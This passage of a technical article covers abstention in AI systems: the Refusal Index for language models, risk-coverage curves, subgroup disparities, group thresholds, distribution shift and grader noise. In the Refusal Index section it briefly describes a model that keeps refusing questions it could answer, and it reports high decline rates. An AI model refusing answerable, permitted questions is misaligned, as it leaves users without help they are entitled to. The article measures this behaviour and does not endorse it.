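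A better test is whether one value of the index fits the same model at several coverages. Pan and colleagues used four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Across five models, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions. The index varied more for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. This is reasonable evidence that the assumed curve fits the other four models over the coverages tested, but it is only weak evidence about other coverages.

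The method also assumes that a prompt changes only the model's willingness to answer. Pan and colleagues checked whether the same question stayed right or wrong under different prompts, and found over 90% agreement. But they could check only questions the model answered under both prompts, which left out many of the declined questions the method relies on. High agreement is also easy to get when most answers are wrong. Gemma got 6% of its attempted SimpleQA questions right, and two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would match on which questions were right or wrong about 89% of the time.

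The second pass can also inflate the index, because Pan and colleagues count a response as wrong if the model still declines. A model that keeps refusing questions it could answer would then seem to have been right to decline them.

The two-pass estimate can also fall far below the index as defined. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of declining and a 40% chance of error on half of the questions, and a 60% chance of each on the other half. The two probabilities rise together, so the defined index is 1. But if each response is partly random, only 26% of the questions will be both declined and wrong, barely above the 25% expected with no relationship, and the estimate will be about 0.06. A low estimate may therefore reflect randomness in the responses as well as poor judgement.

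Pan and colleagues found some evidence that the estimate is still useful for comparing models. They generated 100 responses to each question, used the share that were answers rather than refusals as a confidence score, and calculated its AUROC. Across models, the Refusal Index correlated at 0.85 with this AUROC, a higher correlation than any other score they tried.

### Results and SimpleQA-style scores

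Pan and colleagues tested 16 models using five datasets. On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation. They conclude that model family matters more than size or accuracy, but most families had only one to three models. Both Claude models declined more than 80% of the questions, so comparing them with models that answered most questions depends heavily on the copula.

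The results for the other four datasets cover five models. The average index was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and 0.56 when an accompanying text supported a false claim. It was 0.24 when the texts contradicted each other and 0.32 when the text lacked the answer. For the last two datasets, Pan and colleagues mixed in an equal number of Wikipedia questions, so these averages don't measure performance on the faulty texts alone.

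SimpleQA itself reports simpler scores. One is accuracy on attempted questions, which is $1-r$. Another, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of that figure and overall accuracy, which works out as

$$F = \frac{2c(1-r)}{1+c}$$

A model can still raise its F-score by guessing instead of abstaining whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$. If its F-score is 0.35, for example, a guess with an 18% chance of being right is expected to raise it. Neither of these scores uses the answers the model would have given had it not abstained, whereas the Refusal Index and distinguishing ability both do.

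The table gives results for five of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The last column shows the range of full-coverage error rates consistent with the first two.

| Model | Attempted | Accuracy on attempts | F-score | Refusal Index | Possible $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 58% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 6–91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 34–84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 32% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 39–81% |
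| Qwen3-235B | 64% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 26–62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 60–66% |

The share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on them are enough to calculate how often a user gets an answer and how often that answer is wrong. They can also show that one model is more useful than another at its own operating point. Qwen3-235B attempted four times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4, with about the same accuracy on attempts, but its lower Refusal Index suggests that it was worse at choosing which questions to decline.

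The share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those attempts don't by themselves show how accurate Qwen3-235B would be if it answered only the 15% of questions it was most confident about.

A single net score gives even less information. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test, AA-Omniscience, that added 1 point for each right answer and subtracted 1 for each wrong one. They report that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero. Each of those models must have been wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted, but we can't tell from the score how many it attempted.

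## What can a good curve hide?

A risk–coverage curve describes one system on one set of cases, as marked by one grader, and usually counts every error equally. The curve may change if any of these conditions does. A modified curve can address some of these problems, but others need evidence from outside the test.

### Easy cases improve every number

Suppose an evaluator adds ten easy cases to ordering A (R R R R R W R R W W). The system gets all ten right and gives each one a higher confidence than any original case.

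| | Ordering A | With ten easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage error rate | 30% | 15% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.961 |
| AURC | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| AUGRC | 0.065 | 0.016 |

Every measure improves, although the system gives the same answers to the original ten cases and ranks them in the same order. AUROC rises because pairing each easy case with each of the three wrong answers adds 30 pairs, all in the right order. Of the original 21 pairs, 19 were in the right order.

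Adding hopeless cases also raises AUROC. If the ten extra cases were all wrong and ranked last, AUROC would rise to 0.978 while the full-coverage error rate more than doubled, to 65%. A wide range of difficulty makes right and wrong answers easier to separate, so AUROCs from different tests aren't comparable.

Evaluators can make this visible by dividing the cases into groups before the test, for example by subject or by difficulty as people judge it. They can then report each group's coverage and risk at the same thresholds. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the cases, the overall risk at threshold $t$ is

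$$r(t) = \frac{\sum_g \pi_g\,c_g(t)\,r_g(t)}{\sum_g \pi_g\,c_g(t)}$$

A reader with a different mix of cases can substitute their own share for each group, provided the cases within each group are similar to theirs. The groups shouldn't be bands of the system's confidence, because that would remove most of the differences in score that the curve is meant to test.

### Risk can rise for a subgroup

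Abstaining can lower a system's overall risk while raising it for some of the people or cases it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explained this with the margin, which is the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong. At threshold $t$, the system gives right answers where the margin $M$ is at least $t$ and wrong answers where it is at most $-t$. It declines everything in between, so its accuracy is

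$$1 - r(t) = \frac{P(M \ge t)}{P(M \ge t) + P(M \le -t)}$$

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve. Raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones if the curve's centre is above zero, and a smaller proportion if it is below zero. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if its full-coverage accuracy is above one half and lowers it if that figure is below one half.

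The table illustrates this with two groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in the larger group and −0.25 in the smaller one, and the threshold is 1 for both.

| | Share of cases | Risk at full coverage | Coverage at the threshold | Risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 15.9% | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| Smaller group | 10% | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
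| All cases | 100% | 20.3% | 50.4% | 8.6% |

The overall curve looks good because the smaller group contributes so few cases.

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Abstaining raised overall accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, it lowered accuracy for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. On three other datasets, the worst group's results were mixed. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to 50%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

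They also compared each system with a reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing which answers to give. The real systems did worse than this reference on the worst group, so abstention widened existing differences between groups.

To address this, the researchers trained models to minimize the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This made accuracy at full coverage more even across groups, and abstaining then generally helped the worst group too. The method needs group labels for the training data, which developers may not have.

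More recent image models have the same problem. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify photographs by matching them with text descriptions. The photographs came from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The models chose between the descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird", and the confidence score was the gap between the two match scores. The table shows how the results changed when the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%.

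| Model | Overall risk | Risk in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 27.9% → 24.6% | 57.2% → 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | 37.2% → 34.7% | 73.0% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP | 14.6% → 10.3% | 51.2% → 52.7% |

SigLIP's small rise may be due to chance. When the descriptions instead named 200 bird species, the worst group's risk at 90% coverage was at most 31%, and it fell as the models abstained more, for all three models. This fits the prediction that whether a group's risk rises or falls with abstention depends on whether its error rate is above or below one half.

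The background seems to be part of the cause. Sahoo and colleagues found that, with the species names, moving a bird between land and water backgrounds changed the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as moving it to another background of the same type. The score therefore partly reflected whether the bird matched its background, although the pasted images may have introduced other effects.

Plotting a separate curve for each group reveals such a problem, but only for groups that the evaluator labeled. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most studies of abstention check only broad protected groups and miss differences between smaller ones.

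### Separate thresholds for each group

Once the groups are known, a system can use a different threshold for each. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, developed a method that aims to keep every group's risk below 10%:

1. Arrange the questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and three levels of difficulty within each subject.
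2. For each difficulty level, find the loosest threshold at which the binomial upper limit on risk is at most 10%. Divide the permitted failure probability by the number of groups, because the method tests several at once.
3. Move up the tree and repeat, using only the questions that the lower levels left unanswered.
4. For a new question, try the most specific threshold first and then the broader ones. Abstain if the question meets none of them.

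They tested it on the ARC-Challenge science questions with 500 random splits of the data. ARC has only one subject here, so the relevant groups were the difficulty levels.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Risk | Trials with risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group thresholds | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
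| Llama-3.1-8B | Group thresholds | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Group thresholds | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3% |

The single threshold did worse when the mix of questions changed. When hard questions made up half of the test instead of a third, Qwen3-4B's risk exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. It never exceeded 10% with a simpler version that set a separate threshold for each difficulty level. These levels came from the model's own confidence, which exaggerated the effect. When they came from another model's confidence, risk exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with the single threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

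Much of the protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a single threshold with the same coverage as the group thresholds, the worst difficulty level exceeded the limit in 1% of trials under either method. This match was almost inevitable because the levels are consecutive slices of one confidence ordering. Answering all the easy questions and some of the medium ones is nearly the same as using one threshold. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about groups that cut across the ordering, such as birds on unusual backgrounds.

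Group thresholds also can't repair a bad ordering within a group. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyzes the case where confidence is unrelated to correctness inside each group. Every threshold then gives the group's overall error rate, so the best policy is to answer every case in groups whose error rate is below the risk limit and none in the others. In the example with normal margins, the smaller group's risk is lowest at full coverage, where it is 60%. Protecting that group without declining all its cases requires better answers or a better confidence score.

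### When deployment cases differ from test cases

A threshold can fail even if the order of the cases stays the same. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 accepts the first eight cases of ordering A, with a risk of 12.5%. If a software update raises every score so that all ten cases exceed 0.6, the risk becomes 30%. The curve hasn't changed, but the system is now at a different point on it, and a new threshold would move it back.

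Ranking answers by confidence can fail if the confidence depends on a clue that stops being reliable. A bird classifier that is more confident when a bird appears against its usual background may rank its answers well when most of the birds it sees are in their usual settings. If most birds in deployment are not, many more of its confident answers will be wrong, and changing the confidence threshold may not help much.

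Salem and colleagues measured the effect of changing a prompt. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Original | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Refitted to the new prompt | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The old threshold failed badly, but the confidence score was still useful because a stricter threshold brought the risk back down. The answers had also become worse. With the new prompt and the old threshold, the system gave wrong answers to 13.7% of all questions (67.4% × 20.3%), compared with 12.6% when it used the standard prompt and answered everything. Salem and colleagues point out that the model was less confident with the new prompt. The lower confidence explains the drop in coverage, but not the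 rise in risk.

In the video test described earlier, Ortiz cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six. Risk with no threshold rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, but risk at the original threshold barely changed (9.4% and 9.3%), while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz considers this a failure because the model's confidence fell very little after it lost two-thirds of the frames. But a user who needed to limit risk could have kept the same threshold and accepted fewer answers.

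An operator can monitor coverage without marking any answers, and a sudden change is a useful warning. But the operator can't work out the new risk from coverage alone. Coverage fell in both of these tests, while risk nearly tripled in one and stayed the same in the other.

Only marked cases from the new setting can show whether the threshold and the ordering still work. Salem and colleagues found that 25 were too few to set a threshold for a 10% limit on risk. Even with no errors, the binomial bound at 95% confidence requires 29 answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, coverage was 27.7% with 50 marked questions and 70.4% with 500.

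### Errors of unequal severity

The usual curve counts a misspelt name and a fatal drug dose as one error each. An evaluator can replace the error indicator $e_i$ with a loss $\ell_i$ that measures the harm of each answer:

$$r(t) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}$$

The vertical axis then shows the average harm per answer, which can exceed 1. A perfect ordering puts the least harmful answers first. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) write in *AUC-based Selective Classification* that a good confidence function orders cases "based on descending loss", so the most harmful answers get the lowest confidence.

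This can reverse a decision about where to set the threshold. Suppose the sixth case in ordering A is a dangerous error with a loss of 10, and the last two are minor errors with a loss of 1 each. If the system answers all ten cases, the average loss is 12/10, or 1.2. Declining the last two cuts the error rate from 30% to 12.5% but raises the average loss to 10/8, or 1.25, because the loss from the dangerous error is now averaged over eight answers instead of ten.

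The confidence score should therefore reflect expected harm as well as the chance of error. A 2% chance of a mistake with a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 2, while a 30% chance of a mistake with a loss of 1 has an expected loss of 0.3. The system should decline the first case before the second, even though its answer to the first is much more likely to be right.

A graded curve solves the problem if people can agree on the losses and the test contains enough serious errors. If a disastrous answer occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. Finding such errors requires tests that target dangerous situations.

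Some tasks have no separate loss for each case. A credit-scoring model, for example, should rank borrowers who default above those who don't, so its quality depends on comparisons between pairs of borrowers. Pugnana and Ruggieri measure how well the model ranks the borrowers it scores at each coverage, and choose which borrowers it abstains on to improve that ranking. The graph then shows ranking quality against coverage.

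### Mistakes by the grader

If a grader reverses each mark at random with probability $\eta$, the expected measured risk is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,r$$

With $\eta = 5\%$, a true risk of 1% looks like 5.9% and a true risk of 30% looks like 32%. An evaluator who knows $\eta$ can reverse the formula to correct the curve.

The formula also explains a result from Salem and colleagues. They reversed 10% of the marks used to set a single threshold for Qwen3-4B, and coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. With that many reversals, even flawless answers would be marked wrong 10% of the time on average, which was the limit on the error rate. They conclude that noisy marks make the system more cautious instead of less safe, but this depends on the type of noise. A grader who tends to accept wrong answers would make the risk look too low, and the resulting threshold would be too loose.

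Real mistakes aren't spread at random either. Jones and colleagues noticed that accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups when the system answered less than 1% of the cases in each. They found that 17 of the 20 highest-confidence examples in those groups had the wrong label. Errors at the highest confidence levels have an especially large effect on AURC.

To correct the curve, someone who can't see the original marks must then re-mark a random sample of answers at each level of confidence. Checking only the answers marked wrong would be misleading, because it could lower the measured risk but never raise it.

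### Costs to people whose cases the system declines

The curve shows how many cases the system declines, but not whether it declines cases from one group, such as one group of patients, far more often than others. In one of the Waterbirds tests with species names, Sahoo and colleagues found that LAION CLIP answered 81.9% of all cases but only 59.9% of those in the least-answered group.

A different confidence score can make coverage more even, but it sometimes raises risk. Scoring confidence only by the strength of the best match cut LAION CLIP's coverage gap from 22 percentage points to 4, but raised overall risk from 7.3% to 9.2%. On NICO++, a set of photos of objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised risk by about 4 points for all three models. For OpenAI CLIP, the change worked no better than adding random noise to the original score.

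Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. A score that accurately reflects each case's chance of error can't be independent of group if errors are more common in one group. Setting the same risk limit for every group doesn't equalize coverage either because, as Salem and colleagues warn, a group with a high error rate will receive fewer answers.

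Plotting each group's coverage against overall coverage shows who is being declined, but not what happens to them afterwards. If a person handles every declined case and gets a fraction $h$ of them wrong, the error rate across all cases is

$$cr + (1-c)\,h$$

The earlier system has 70% coverage and 10% risk. Its combined error rate with reviewers is 13% if they get 20% of the declined cases wrong, and 25% if they get 60% wrong. The evaluator must measure $h$ on the declined cases, since these may be harder for people too.

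Even this total omits delays, reviewers' time and people who give up. On the curve, a patient who sees a specialist the same afternoon and a patient who never gets a diagnosis each count as one abstention. A penalty for each abstention can include these effects if someone has measured them. That requires following the cases the system declined and recording how long people waited, whether they got an answer and whether it was right.
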